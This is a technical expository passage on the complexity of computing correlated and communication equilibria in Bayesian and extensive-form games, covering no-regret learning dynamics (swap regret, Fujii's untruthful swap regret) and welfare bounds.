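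In the game with the two rooms, suppose a mediator hears which person the first player saw, recommends a room, and forgets the conversation before it talks to the second player. A list of rooms written in advance would do just as well, so finding the mediator's best recommendations means solving the maximum cut problem. A mediator that remembers both reports can choose a separate recommendation for each pair of reports. The incentive constraints still connect its choices for different pairs, but they are linear.

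Games with several moves have a further kind of equilibrium, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator is forgetful in the same way. It knows what each player knows when she has to move and recommends one action at a time, but it cannot use what one player knows to advise another. In a Bayesian game where each player moves once, this is the agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium.

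*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold. The problem is NP-complete for extensive-form correlated equilibria. For equilibria in which the mediator hands out whole strategies at the start, it is PSPACE-hard if the number of players can vary. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

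One reason for the difficulty is that the answer may be too long to write down. Cheval and colleagues construct games with a short description in which every optimal equilibrium mixes exponentially many strategy profiles. They also find that the best Nash equilibrium is probably easier to identify than the best correlated equilibrium in these games, whereas usually the correlated equilibrium is easier. However, their PSPACE result concerns general trees of moves and does not establish the same for Bayesian games.

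### When players can prove what they know

Equilibria in which the mediator asks players for information are easier to compute if players cannot lie. In what Zhang and Sandholm call a full-certification equilibrium, a player can either prove what she knows or stay silent. The programme then shrinks from roughly the square of the size of the tree to little more than the size of the tree. Certification also helps the receiver in the earlier game, where the sender always wants the receiver to choose h. The mediator can recommend h if the sender proves that her type is H, and l otherwise. A sender of type L cannot obtain h, so the receiver always earns 1 instead of the 1/2 she could expect when the sender could lie.

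Between these extremes, a player may be able to tell some lies but not others. The method still finds the best equilibrium if the possible lies satisfy the nested range condition, which requires that a player who can pretend to be some type can also tell every lie available to that type. The condition fails, for example, if job applicants can exaggerate their experience by at most one year. An applicant with three years can then claim four, and one with four can claim five, but the applicant with three cannot claim five.

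An employer who wants only applicants with at least four years cannot select them by rewarding honesty, because those with three would claim four. She can instead hire everyone who claims five, because applicants with four years will lie and claim five, while those with three cannot. Without the condition, the linear programme still finds the best equilibrium with honest reports, but an arrangement that relies on lies may be better.

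Zhang and Sandholm tested their programmes on standard two-player games. The table gives the highest total payoff and the computing time for two of these games, a ridesharing game and a game between a smuggler and a sheriff. The figures for extensive-form correlated equilibria come from an earlier paper.

| Kind of equilibrium | Ridesharing | Sheriff |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive-form correlated | 9.367 (12 min 31 s) | 15.000 (2.46 s) |
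| Communication | 9.592 (3 min 9 s) | 0.820 (17 min 7 s) |
| Full certification | 9.622 (0.16 s) | 15.000 (1.78 s) |

In the ridesharing game, the mediator does better when it can pass information between players. In the sheriff game, the need to keep players honest removes almost all of the benefit. Although communication equilibria are the ones with a polynomial-time guarantee, they were often the slowest to compute in practice, because the square of a large tree's size is very large.

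### High precision

For a long time, researchers had no evidence that finding a single correlated equilibrium could be hard in any class of games. The standard techniques for proving PPAD-hardness do not work for problems where any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, as is true of correlated equilibria. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues found a way around this limitation in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (November 2026).

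They study games in which a strategy is a list of numbers satisfying given linear inequalities and each player's payoff is linear in her own strategy. They prove that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard, and so at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even with a fixed number of players. The result applies when the permitted error is exponentially small in the length of the game's description and the answer must list at most a polynomial number of strategy profiles.

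The result also holds for errors that shrink only polynomially, under the further assumption that the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. This conjecture, which also appears in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), concerns circular systems of simple arithmetic constraints, like those in the hardness proof for first-price auctions. The conjecture is that finding approximate solutions remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the constraints may fail completely. OpenAI recently announced a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues still state this part of their result as conditional until human experts have verified the proof.

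The argument starts from a game of imitation. One player picks a point $x$ and wants it to be close to the other player's point $y$, while the other wants $y$ to be close to $f(x)$ for some function $f$. In a Nash equilibrium, $x = y = f(x)$, so finding one means finding a fixed point of $f$, which is PPAD-hard in general. In a correlated equilibrium, the recommended points need only form what Anagnostides and colleagues call a fixed set, meaning that each point is an average of values that $f$ takes on the set. For $f(x) = 1 - x$, the only fixed point is $1/2$, but $\{0, 1\}$ is also a fixed set because $f$ swaps 0 and 1.

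To recover a fixed point from such a set, they slow the function down so that it moves each point only a small part of the way towards $f(x)$. If $f(x) = 1 - x$ moves points only a hundredth of the way, 0 goes to 0.01 instead of 1, so 0 and 1 no longer swap. A set with few points cannot stay spread out when every step is tiny, so its points must lie close together, near a fixed point. A set with very many points could still go round in a large circle, so the proof limits the number of points. No single speed works for every function, so the proof runs copies of the function at several speeds at once. The AI model Astra GPT-6.0 supplied this idea.

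Bayesian games belong to the class that Anagnostides and colleagues study, since a randomised strategy lists, for each type, probabilities that sum to 1. But the hardness proof does not apply to Bayesian games, because it relies on extra inequalities, which their strategies lack, that force one coordinate of a strategy to approximate the square of another. Anagnostides and colleagues explicitly leave open the complexity of correlated equilibria in Bayesian and extensive-form games.

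Even in the agent normal form, finding a correlated equilibrium becomes hard with a small extra requirement. Anagnostides and Zheng consider correlated equilibria in which the advice has no value, meaning that each player could do equally well by ignoring it and always taking the same action. Regulators might want this of pricing algorithms, to prevent them from exploiting information about their competitors. The mediator's scheme in Chicken meets the requirement, because a driver who always dares also expects 5.25. The mixture of high and low strategies in the small auction does not meet it, because a bidder with value 10 expects about 3.81 from following the advice but only 3.5 from the best fixed bid.

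Anagnostides and Zheng prove that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in the agent normal form of two-player Bayesian games, even with constant error and a constant number of actions per type. Their proof also uses an imitation game, in which obedience requires a player's recommendation to be close to her best guess about the other's action. If the advice has no value, that guess can hardly change from one recommendation to the next. The recommendations are then almost constant, so the players act almost independently and the correlated equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium.

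## Learning through repeated play

Finding an equilibrium with a linear programme requires someone who knows the whole game and solves for everyone's behaviour at once. In repeated play, each player instead follows her own rule for adjusting to past rounds, and the record of those rounds correlates the players' actions in place of a mediator. In a game with types, suitable rules lead to communication equilibria, but only to those that could also be produced by drawing a strategy profile at random.

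### Swap regret

Suppose the players repeat a game without types for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ each player $i$ picks a distribution $\pi_i^t$ over her actions, and the players then act independently. Write $\pi^t$ for the resulting distribution over action profiles. Player $i$'s swap regret is

$$R_i = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^t}\big[v_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^t}\big[v_i(a)\big] \Big),$$

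where $\phi$ ranges over all functions from her actions to her actions. It measures how much more she would have earned if she had consistently played $\phi(a_i)$ wherever she played $a_i$.

Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the $T$ distributions. Dividing the formula by $T$ gives the most that player $i$ could gain by disobeying a mediator that draws its recommendations from $\bar\pi$. So if every player's regret is at most $\varepsilon T$, then $\bar\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium.

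Four rounds of Chicken illustrate this. Suppose both drivers swerve in two rounds, and each driver dares once in the other two while the other swerves. Each driver earned 7 in the round in which she dared and would have earned 6 by swerving. In the three rounds in which she swerved, she earned 6, 6 and 2, for a total of 14. Daring in those rounds would have earned her 7, 7 and 0, the same total. Neither driver therefore has any swap regret, and the frequencies of the outcomes over the four rounds are exactly the probabilities in the mediator's scheme for Chicken.

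A weaker measure, external regret, compares a player's earnings only with what she would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. The multiplicative weights method is an easy way to keep it small. The player keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With $N$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, her external regret over $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{T \log N}$.

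Low external regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player must decide whether to obey before she hears her recommendation. Fujii considers this unnatural in most situations, since a player who has heard her recommendation can usually still ignore it. Earlier results for Bayesian games showed convergence only to equilibria of this kind.

### Regret for a player with types

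In Fujii's version of a repeated Bayesian game, player $i$ chooses a distribution $\pi_i^t(\cdot \mid \theta_i)$ over actions in round $t$ for every type $\theta_i$ she might have. The players then see one another's choices, and each receives her expected payoff over the random draw of types and actions. Let $u_i^t(\theta_i, a_i)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff in round $t$ from action $a_i$ when her type is $\theta_i$.

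There are several ways to extend swap regret to this setting, and each leads to a different equilibrium. Fujii sets three of them side by side:

| Regret | What the player may change in hindsight | What average play approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Type-wise swap regret | For each type, replace each action with another | Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium |
| Untruthful swap regret | For each type, use what another type played, then replace each action with another | Communication equilibrium |
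| Strategy swap regret | Replace each whole strategy with another | Strategic-form correlated equilibrium |

Untruthful swap regret is the one that Fujii introduced. Its formula is

$$R_i^{\text{US}} = \max_{\psi,\, \phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i^t(\cdot \mid \psi(\theta_i))}\, u_i^t\big(\theta_i, \phi(\theta_i, a_i)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i^t(\cdot \mid \theta_i)}\, u_i^t(\theta_i, a_i) \Big].$$

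The functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ are the lie and the disobedience from the definition of communication equilibrium, although players don't report anything during repeated play. The regret measures how much more a player of type $\theta_i$ would have earned if she had looked up the action she was going to play as type $\psi(\theta_i)$ and then used $\phi$ to choose her own action in response. With only one type, $\psi$ can only return that type, so the formula reduces to ordinary swap regret.

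### Two rounds by hand

Suppose player 1 is a matcher or an avoider with equal probability, and each player chooses left or right. A matcher earns 1 if she chooses the same side as player 2, and an avoider earns 1 if she chooses the other side. Player 2 has one type and always earns 0, so she never has regret. She chooses left in round 1 and right in round 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total payoff |
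|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | left | right | 0 |
| Player 1 as a matcher | left, earns 1 | right, earns 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 as an avoider | left, earns 0 | left, earns 1 | 1 |

The matcher could not have done better. For the avoider there are four cases to compare:

| Whose choices she uses | What she does with them | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The avoider's | Follows them | 0 | 1 | 1 |
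| The avoider's | Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The matcher's | Follows them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The matcher's | Does the opposite | 1 | 1 | 2 |

She could also use the matcher's choices and then go to one side regardless, which earns 1. Her best change therefore gains 1, and since she is an avoider half the time,

$$R_1^{\text{US}} = \tfrac12 (2 - 2) + \tfrac12 (2 - 1) = \tfrac12 .$$

That averages 1/4 over two rounds. The avoider's type-wise swap regret is zero because only the double deviation helps her, and no change to her own choices does.

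A mediator that bases its recommendations on these two rounds would give the avoider the same opportunity. It would pick one of the rounds by coin toss, ask player 1 for her type, and recommend what that type did in that round. An honest avoider is always told "left" and wins half the time. If she claims to be a matcher, she learns which side player 2 will choose, goes to the other side, and always wins. Lying raises her payoff by 1/2 when she is an avoider, or by 1/4 on average over her types.

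### Why low regret gives a communication equilibrium

The same reasoning proves Fujii's theorem. Define the average play of $T$ rounds as the rule

$$\bar\pi(\theta; a) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid \theta_j).$$

A mediator can carry out this rule by secretly picking a round $t$, each with probability $1/T$, and drawing every player's recommendation from what her reported type did in that round. Suppose player $i$ has type $\theta_i$, reports $\psi(\theta_i)$, and plays $\phi(\theta_i, a_i)$ when she hears $a_i$. Her report changes only her own recommendation, because the mediator draws the others' from $\pi_j^t(\cdot \mid \theta_j)$ whatever she says. If the mediator picked round $t$, she therefore expects

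$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i^t(\cdot \mid \psi(\theta_i))}\, u_i^t\big(\theta_i, \phi(\theta_i, a_i)\big).$$

If she is honest and obedient, she expects the same expression with $\theta_i$ in place of $\psi(\theta_i)$ and $a_i$ in place of $\phi(\theta_i, a_i)$. Averaging the difference over her types and over the $T$ rounds gives the sum in the definition of untruthful swap regret, divided by $T$. No deviation can therefore gain her more than $R_i^{\text{US}}/T$, and the best one gains exactly that. Average play is an $\varepsilon$-approximate communication equilibrium with $\varepsilon = \max_i R_i^{\text{US}}/T$. $\blacksquare$

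The guarantee is only ex ante, because the regret averages over a player's own types.

### Deviations as matrices

The remaining step is to find a way of playing that keeps untruthful swap regret small whatever the other players do. Fujii's algorithm represents a player's behaviour in one round as a vector $x$, with an entry $x(\theta_i, a_i)$ for each type and action. The entries for each type sum to 1. A deviation is a matrix $Q$ that turns $x$ into the changed behaviour $Qx$.

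In the two-round example, order the entries as matcher-left, matcher-right, avoider-left, avoider-right. The avoider's best deviation, with the matcher left alone, is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $Q$ has four two-by-two blocks. The top left block leaves the matcher's behaviour unchanged. The bottom left block makes the avoider do the opposite of the matcher, and the bottom right block is zero because the avoider no longer uses her own choices. In round 1 the behaviour was $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which $Q$ turns into $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, so the avoider goes right.

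In general, $Q$ has a block for each pair of a true type and an imitated type. A player can also choose her deviation at random. If she imitates $\theta_i'$ with probability $W(\theta_i, \theta_i')$ when her type is $\theta_i$, each column of the corresponding block sums to $W(\theta_i, \theta_i')$. The payoff from $Qx$ is linear in $Q$, so finding the best deviation in hindsight means maximising a linear function over a set of matrices.

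### Playing a fixed point

In each round the algorithm has a matrix $Q^t$, a mixture of deviations that gives more weight to those that would have paid off so far. It then chooses behaviour that this matrix does not change:

$$Q^t x^t = x^t .$$

Such a behaviour always exists, and a standard eigenvector calculation finds it. For the matrix above, the solutions are the behaviours $(p, 1-p, 1-p, p)$, in which the avoider goes right as often as the matcher goes left. So once a player begins to regret that her avoider did not do the opposite of her matcher, she makes the avoider do the opposite.

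The fixed point makes the problem easier because it replaces a comparison with her own play by a comparison between matrices. Let $\bar u^t$ list her expected payoffs for each type and action, multiplied by the probability of the type, and let $\langle \cdot, \cdot \rangle$ multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For any deviation $Q$, her regret at not having used it is

$$\sum_t \langle Q x^t, \bar u^t \rangle - \sum_t \langle x^t, \bar u^t \rangle \;=\; \sum_t \langle Q x^t, \bar u^t \rangle - \sum_t \langle Q^t x^t, \bar u^t \rangle .$$

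The right side is the external regret of the algorithm's matrices $Q^t$ against the single matrix $Q$, so the algorithm only has to choose matrices that do nearly as well as the best fixed one. Geoffrey Gordon and colleagues introduced this method in 2008 for regret in general, and ordinary swap regret algorithms work the same way.

### Splitting the choice of a matrix

Standard methods can already choose the matrices efficiently, but Fujii gets a better bound by splitting the choice into many small ones. For each true type, one small problem is which type to imitate. For each combination of a true type, an imitated type and an action that the imitated type would take, another is which action to take instead. With $|\Theta_i|$ types and $|A_i|$ actions this makes

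$$|\Theta_i| + |\Theta_i|^2 |A_i|$$

small problems, each with at most $|\Theta_i|$ or $|A_i|$ options. The two-round example has ten, with two options each. With ten types and five actions there are 510, although a player of any single type already has $10 \times 5^5 = 31{,}250$ possible deviations.

One round of the algorithm then goes as follows.

1. A separate copy of a method such as multiplicative weights gives the current probabilities for each small problem. Multiplying the probability of imitating a type by the probability of each response to its actions gives the matrix $Q^t$.
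2. The player solves $Q^t x^t = x^t$ and plays $x^t$.
3. She sees what the other players did and works out her expected payoff for each of her types and actions.
4. She updates every copy with what its options would have earned, weighted by how much that small problem mattered in this round.

The total regret stays small because few of these copies count against her. The best deviation in hindsight imitates only one type for each true type. For a given true type, the regret therefore comes from the copy that chose whom to imitate and from the $|A_i|$ copies that responded to the imitated type's actions. The first contributes something of the order of $\sqrt{T \log |\Theta_i|}$. The others share the $T$ rounds among them, because the imitated type takes each action only some of the time. If each action comes up equally often, together they contribute about

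$$|A_i| \sqrt{\frac{T}{|A_i|} \log |A_i|} = \sqrt{T\, |A_i| \log |A_i|}\,.$$

Averaging over true types does not change either figure.

### How fast regret can shrink

Fujii (2025), in *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games*, states that the upper bound is sublinear in the number of rounds, so that average regret goes to zero, and that it is tight in terms of the number of types. This is more limited than the statement in the 2023 version, where Fujii called the bound tight up to a constant factor. In that version, the regret of a player with $K$ types and $m$ actions is at most of the order of

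$$\max\Big(\sqrt{T \log K},\ \sqrt{T\, m \log m}\Big),$$

plus a term that does not grow with the number of rounds. The part that depends on types has a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$.

This bound depends on the number of types only through its logarithm, so the required number of rounds grows slowly as types are added. Ignoring constants, a player with ten types and five actions needs about 3,200 rounds to bring her average regret down to 0.05. She needs the same number of rounds with a thousand types, and about 5,500 with a million.

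The lower bound shows that even the logarithm is unavoidable. Suppose a player has two actions, and for each type and round a fair coin flip determines which action earns 1 and which earns 0. No algorithm can expect to win more than half the time. But if the player's behaviour as each of her $K$ types is like a separate random sequence, one of these sequences will by luck have won more than half its rounds, by a margin of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$. Her regret for not having imitated that type is therefore of the same order.

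An algorithm could avoid this by behaving identically for all types, so that no type would gain by imitating another. Fujii therefore gives half of the types predictable payoffs that force the algorithm to treat them differently. With sixteen types, for example, the rounds are divided into three long blocks, and for each of eight types the better action stays the same throughout a block. Each of these eight types has a different one of the eight possible sequences of better actions. For one type, left is better in all three blocks, so a player of that type must almost always play left, or she would regret not always playing it. But the algorithm cannot tell which type that is until the last block, so in the first block it must play left for all four types for which left is better in that block.

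The algorithm has some freedom in later blocks. For instance, it can keep the same action for two consecutive blocks without causing any regret among these types. Much of Fujii's proof shows that different types must still behave differently often enough. The other eight types, whose payoffs really are coin tosses, can then imitate whichever of the first eight took the luckier action in each block.

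### What the players need to know

These dynamics are uncoupled, meaning that a player does not need to know the others' payoffs. But to work out $u_i^t(\theta_i, a_i)$, she must know how likely the others' types are given her own, or at least be able to sample from that distribution. In Fujii's protocol she also sees the others' complete strategies after each round, including what they would have done as types that did not occur. She needs her own expected payoff for every combination of her possible types and actions, so a bidder with twenty values and ten possible bids needs 200 of these per round.

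A bidder in a real series of auctions sees much less than the theorem assumes. She knows her own value and result in each auction, and perhaps the winning bid. The theorem is therefore more useful for computing an equilibrium than for predicting where actual bidders will end up. A computer that simulates all the players has the required information or can estimate it by sampling. With Fujii's algorithm, it finds an approximate communication equilibrium in polynomial time with high probability.

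### Why average play stops at three quarters

The players act independently within each round, so average play is always strategy-representable. In the matching game, two players must choose the same side unless both are special. Average play therefore wins with probability at most 3/4, while a communication equilibrium wins every time.

At 3/4, all three kinds of regret in the table are zero. Always choosing left is an equilibrium, and imitating the other type changes nothing because both types choose left. The missing quarter does not count as regret because no player could have recovered it by changing only her own behaviour.

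This limit comes from the form of the play, not from how fast the players learn, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. The players can win more often only if one of them gets information about the other's type within the round. A mediator that asks for types can provide this information. So can a conversation before each round, because if player 1 says which type she is and which side she will choose, player 2 can always choose correctly. But adding conversation creates a different game, in which a strategy also covers what to say. Low regret in that game would not guarantee that the players learn to talk usefully, since they could still ignore each other and always choose left.

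Fujii shows that a communication equilibrium is strategy-representable exactly when it is also an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. The game with four boxes has an equilibrium of this kind when a guesser of type A gets 0.7 for declining. If she gets only 0.3, the same behaviour has no type-wise swap regret, but a guesser of type A would regret not having used type B's advice to narrow down the boxes. Players who keep untruthful swap regret low therefore cannot settle on this behaviour.

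Low regret also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach, or whether they settle on a single one. A mediator that wants the best communication equilibrium still has to search for it. The restriction's one benefit is that guarantees on the players' total payoff carry over from Bayes-Nash equilibria to average play.

### Learning whole strategies

For a recommendation-only equilibrium, average play must leave a player no profitable deviation even when she sees her entire list of actions, one for each type. The corresponding strategy swap regret is ordinary swap regret with strategies in place of actions, so ordinary swap regret algorithms work in principle. However, the best standard bound for $N$ options is of order $\sqrt{T N \log N}$, and here $N = |A_i|^{|\Theta_i|}$, which is exponential in the number of types. Fujii improves slightly on this direct approach, but his method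 still needs exponentially many rounds in the number of types.

Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, removed the number of types from the count altogether. Their dynamics reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate strategic-form correlated equilibrium in

$$\left(\frac{\log |A_i|}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$$

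rounds. The guarantee is interim, so it holds for every type separately, including rare ones. Types still add to the work within a round, but only about in proportion to their number.

Each player runs several copies of multiplicative weights at different speeds and uses one of them at random in each round. With three copies, for example, the fast one updates every round and restarts every 100 rounds. The middle one updates every 100 rounds and restarts every 10,000. The slow one updates every 10,000 rounds and runs for a million.

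To see why this limits swap regret, consider what a player could gain by replacing the slow copy's strategies. The slow copy does not change its behaviour for 10,000 rounds, so replacing a strategy means using another fixed strategy for those rounds. But the middle copy starts afresh at the beginning of the same 10,000 rounds, and its external regret is low, so it already earns almost as much as the best fixed strategy. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the average payoffs of the fast, middle and slow copies, replacing the slow copy's strategies earns at most about $r_2$. Replacing the middle copy's earns at most about $r_1$ in the same way, and replacing the fast copy's earns at most 1, the highest possible payoff. The average gain is therefore at most about

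$$\frac{(1 - r_1) + (r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3)}{3} = \frac{1 - r_3}{3} \le \frac13 .$$

With $1/\varepsilon$ copies instead of three, the limit is about $\varepsilon$ plus the copies' own external regret. Each additional copy multiplies the number of rounds by the same factor, so the number of rounds has $1/\varepsilon$ in its exponent.

This method already existed for large sets of options. An earlier application to Bayesian games treated each whole strategy as an option. With $K$ types there are $|A_i|^K$ strategies, so multiplicative weights needs a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of that number, $K \log |A_i|$. Peng and Rubinstein instead run multiplicative weights separately for each type and combine the results into a strategy. In an auction, for example, what a bidder would bid with value 4 does not affect her payoff when her value is 10. Regret therefore stays small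 for each type separately, and the number of rounds depends on $\log |A_i|$ rather than $K \log |A_i|$.

The guarantee applies only if the mediator picks a round, then one of a player's copies, and draws every entry on her list from that copy. If it picked a new copy for each entry, obedient players would earn the same, but a player who read her whole list might learn something different from it.

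Removing the types does not make the method practical. The table gives the approximate number of rounds for a bidder who has ten possible bids and payoffs between 0 and 1. The figures for untruthful swap regret and for ordinary swap regret over all strategies omit constant factors.

| Gain still allowed | Values | Communication equilibrium (Fujii) | Strategic form, ordinary swap regret | Strategic form (Peng and Rubinstein) |
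|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 260 | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | $4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 0.3 | 40 | 260 | $10^{43}$ | $4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 0.15 | 40 | 1,000 | $4 \times 10^{43}$ | $2 \times 10^{59}$ |

The number of rounds Peng and Rubinstein require does not change when the number of values doubles. When the error halves, it grows enormously, while Fujii's number for communication equilibria only quadruples. The figures are not quite comparable, because Peng and Rubinstein's guarantee applies to every type and the others are averages over types. Even so, average play reaches a good approximation to some communication equilibrium far sooner than these methods guarantee a comparable approximation to a strategic-form equilibrium.

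### Why games with several moves are harder

Peng and Rubinstein also prove that nothing similar is possible in general extensive-form games. For some fixed error, polynomial-time learning dynamics need a number of rounds that is almost polynomial in the size of the game, which grows faster than any power of its logarithm. This nearly matches the known algorithms, which need a polynomial number of rounds for any fixed error. The proof assumes that no algorithm only somewhat slower than polynomial time can solve every problem in PPAD. The result holds even for coarse correlated equilibria.

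The proof relies on the players' memory of earlier moves. It starts with a Bayesian game whose approximate Bayes-Nash equilibria are hard to find, and has the players repeat it many times within a single larger game. A mediator implements the average play from $T$ rounds of learning by secretly picking one of those rounds. But a player can compare the moves she has seen with the $T$ possibilities. After a number of repetitions proportional to $\log T$, she can predict the others' behaviour almost as well as if she knew the mediator's choice. The players then act almost independently given what they know, and their behaviour comes close to a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the hard game. An algorithm could therefore find an approximate equilibrium by simulating the learning.

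The larger game also has a third player, who picks one of the other two players and a type, and earns whatever she gains by choosing a better action than that player. She stops the others from supporting bad moves with threats of later retaliation. In an ordinary Bayesian game, everybody moves once, so there are no earlier moves from which to guess the mediator's choice.

*A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that no algorithm for a single player facing an adversary can bring her average swap regret below $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds polynomial in both the size of the game tree and $1/\varepsilon$.

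### Linear swap regret

Untruthful swap regret is also a special case of linear swap regret, which applies outside Bayesian games too. Linear swap regret is defined whenever a player's possible behaviours form a convex set, such as the set of lists $x$ above. It allows every deviation $x \mapsto Mx + b$ that maps each possible behaviour to a possible behaviour, where $M$ is a matrix and $b$ a fixed list of numbers. In a finite Bayesian game, these deviations are exactly Fujii's block matrices, because each new probability must be a linear function of the old ones that never becomes negative, and the probabilities for each type must still sum to 1. Fujii's algorithm therefore also minimises linear swap regret in Bayesian games, a problem that Mansour and colleagues had posed in 2022.

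Recent progress has mostly concerned general convex sets. In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm whose linear swap regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The previous efficient algorithm for general sets had a bound of at least order $d^4\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that for some sets no algorithm can do better than $d\sqrt{T}$ when $T$ is large. Their proof resembles that of Fujii's lower bound in that an adversary forces the player to vary her behaviour, which gives more scope for profitable deviations in hindsight.

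For ordinary Bayesian games, the general algorithm does not improve on Fujii's rate. A bidder with twenty values and ten bids has $d = 200$ coordinates. Ignoring constants, the general algorithm needs about $40{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, while Fujii's needs about $23/\varepsilon^2$ because it uses the fact that each type's probabilities form a separate distribution. The general algorithm becomes useful when behaviour for different types is linked, because Fujii's way of splitting the problem then no longer works. For example, a bidder might have to keep her expected spending below a budget, so that bidding more with one value means bidding less with another.

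The general algorithm keeps a running total of the difference between what the player did and an imagined record in which she always chose a best reply, without having to learn which matrix to use. In each round it solves a small zero-sum game to choose behaviour that does not push the total further in its current direction, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total then grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The bound requires rescaling the set of behaviours beforehand. This step may be slow, and the running time does not include it.

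The same algorithm also controls profile swap regret, which *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) introduced to measure whether an opponent can exploit a learning player. An opponent who knows how a player learns may be able to teach her bad habits and then exploit them. A player is safe from this kind of manipulation exactly when she has no profile swap regret in the long run. A bidder who learns over many auctions has reason to want both this protection and low untruthful swap regret.

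## How good the resulting equilibria are for the players

Players who keep their regret low approach some communication equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. To measure how good an equilibrium is, let $W(\theta; a)$ be the social welfare, usually the sum of the players' payoffs. The benchmark is the highest welfare that anyone could achieve by choosing the best actions for every combination of types:

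$$\mathrm{OPT} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{a} W(\theta; a)\Big].$$

The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by this benchmark, and the price of stability is the welfare of the best equilibrium divided by it. With non-negative payoffs, both lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. For a class of games, each is the lowest value in any game of the class.

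In the matching game, the benchmark is winning every time. In the worst equilibrium, the players win half the time, for example when both toss coins. No equilibrium can be worse, because either player can ensure they win half the time by tossing her own coin.

| Mediator | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Hands out whole strategies | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Asks for types | 1/2 | 1 |

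A mediator that asks players for their types can produce every equilibrium that a mediator can produce by drawing strategies without asking. In any given game, the best equilibrium with asking is therefore at least as good, and the worst at least as bad, so the price of stability is at least as high and the price of anarchy at least as low.

### Why the benchmark is hard to reach

The benchmark uses everybody's type to choose each player's action, but a player without a mediator knows only her own. Fujii calls the resulting loss the strategy-representability gap. It is the welfare of the best strategy profile divided by the benchmark:

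$$\frac{\max_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\big[W(\theta; s(\theta))\big]}{\mathrm{OPT}} .$$

This ratio is 3/4 in the matching game but close to zero in other games. Suppose chance draws two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 99, and player $i$ of 100 players learns only the remainder of $xi + y$ after division by 100. Welfare is the number of players who name $x$. Two neighbouring players could find $x$ by subtracting one remainder from the other, so the benchmark is 100. But a single remainder reveals nothing about $x$, so on average only one player names it, whatever strategies they use.

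No Bayes-Nash equilibrium can do better than the best strategy profile. A useful guarantee must therefore restrict the prior, the payoffs or both.

### Smoothness

The standard way to bound the price of anarchy is an argument that Tim Roughgarden developed for games without private information. Let $a^*$ be the best action profile. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every action profile $a$,

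$$\sum_i v_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\, W(a^*) - \mu\, W(a).$$

Each term on the left is one player's payoff if she switches to her part of the best outcome while the others keep their current actions. The condition requires the sum of these payoffs to be large whenever the current outcome is much worse than the best one.

In an equilibrium no player gains by switching. If welfare is the sum of payoffs, then

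$$W(a) = \sum_i v_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_i v_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\, W(a^*) - \mu\, W(a),$$

and rearranging gives $W(a) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\, W(a^*)$. Averaging over the mediator's recommendations gives the same bound for correlated equilibria. There the switch may also depend on the action a player is told to take, because a correlated equilibrium rules out those deviations too. This weaker requirement is called conditional smoothness.

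With private information, a player cannot switch to her action in the best outcome, because that action depends on types she does not know. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos showed in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* that a smoothness proof for the game with public types still gives a welfare guarantee for coarse correlated equilibria when the types are private. Under conditional smoothness, Fujii extends the bound $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ from Bayes-Nash equilibria to strategy-representable communication equilibria, the kind that low untruthful swap regret leads to. The extension assumes that types are independent and that each player's payoff depends on everybody's actions but only her own type (private values).

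### Pretending to be somebody else

The proof uses a deviation in which a player draws imaginary types $\theta'$ for everybody, including herself, from the prior. She reports $\theta_i'$ to the mediator and then plays $a_i^*(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}')$, her part of the best outcome for her true type and the others' imaginary types.

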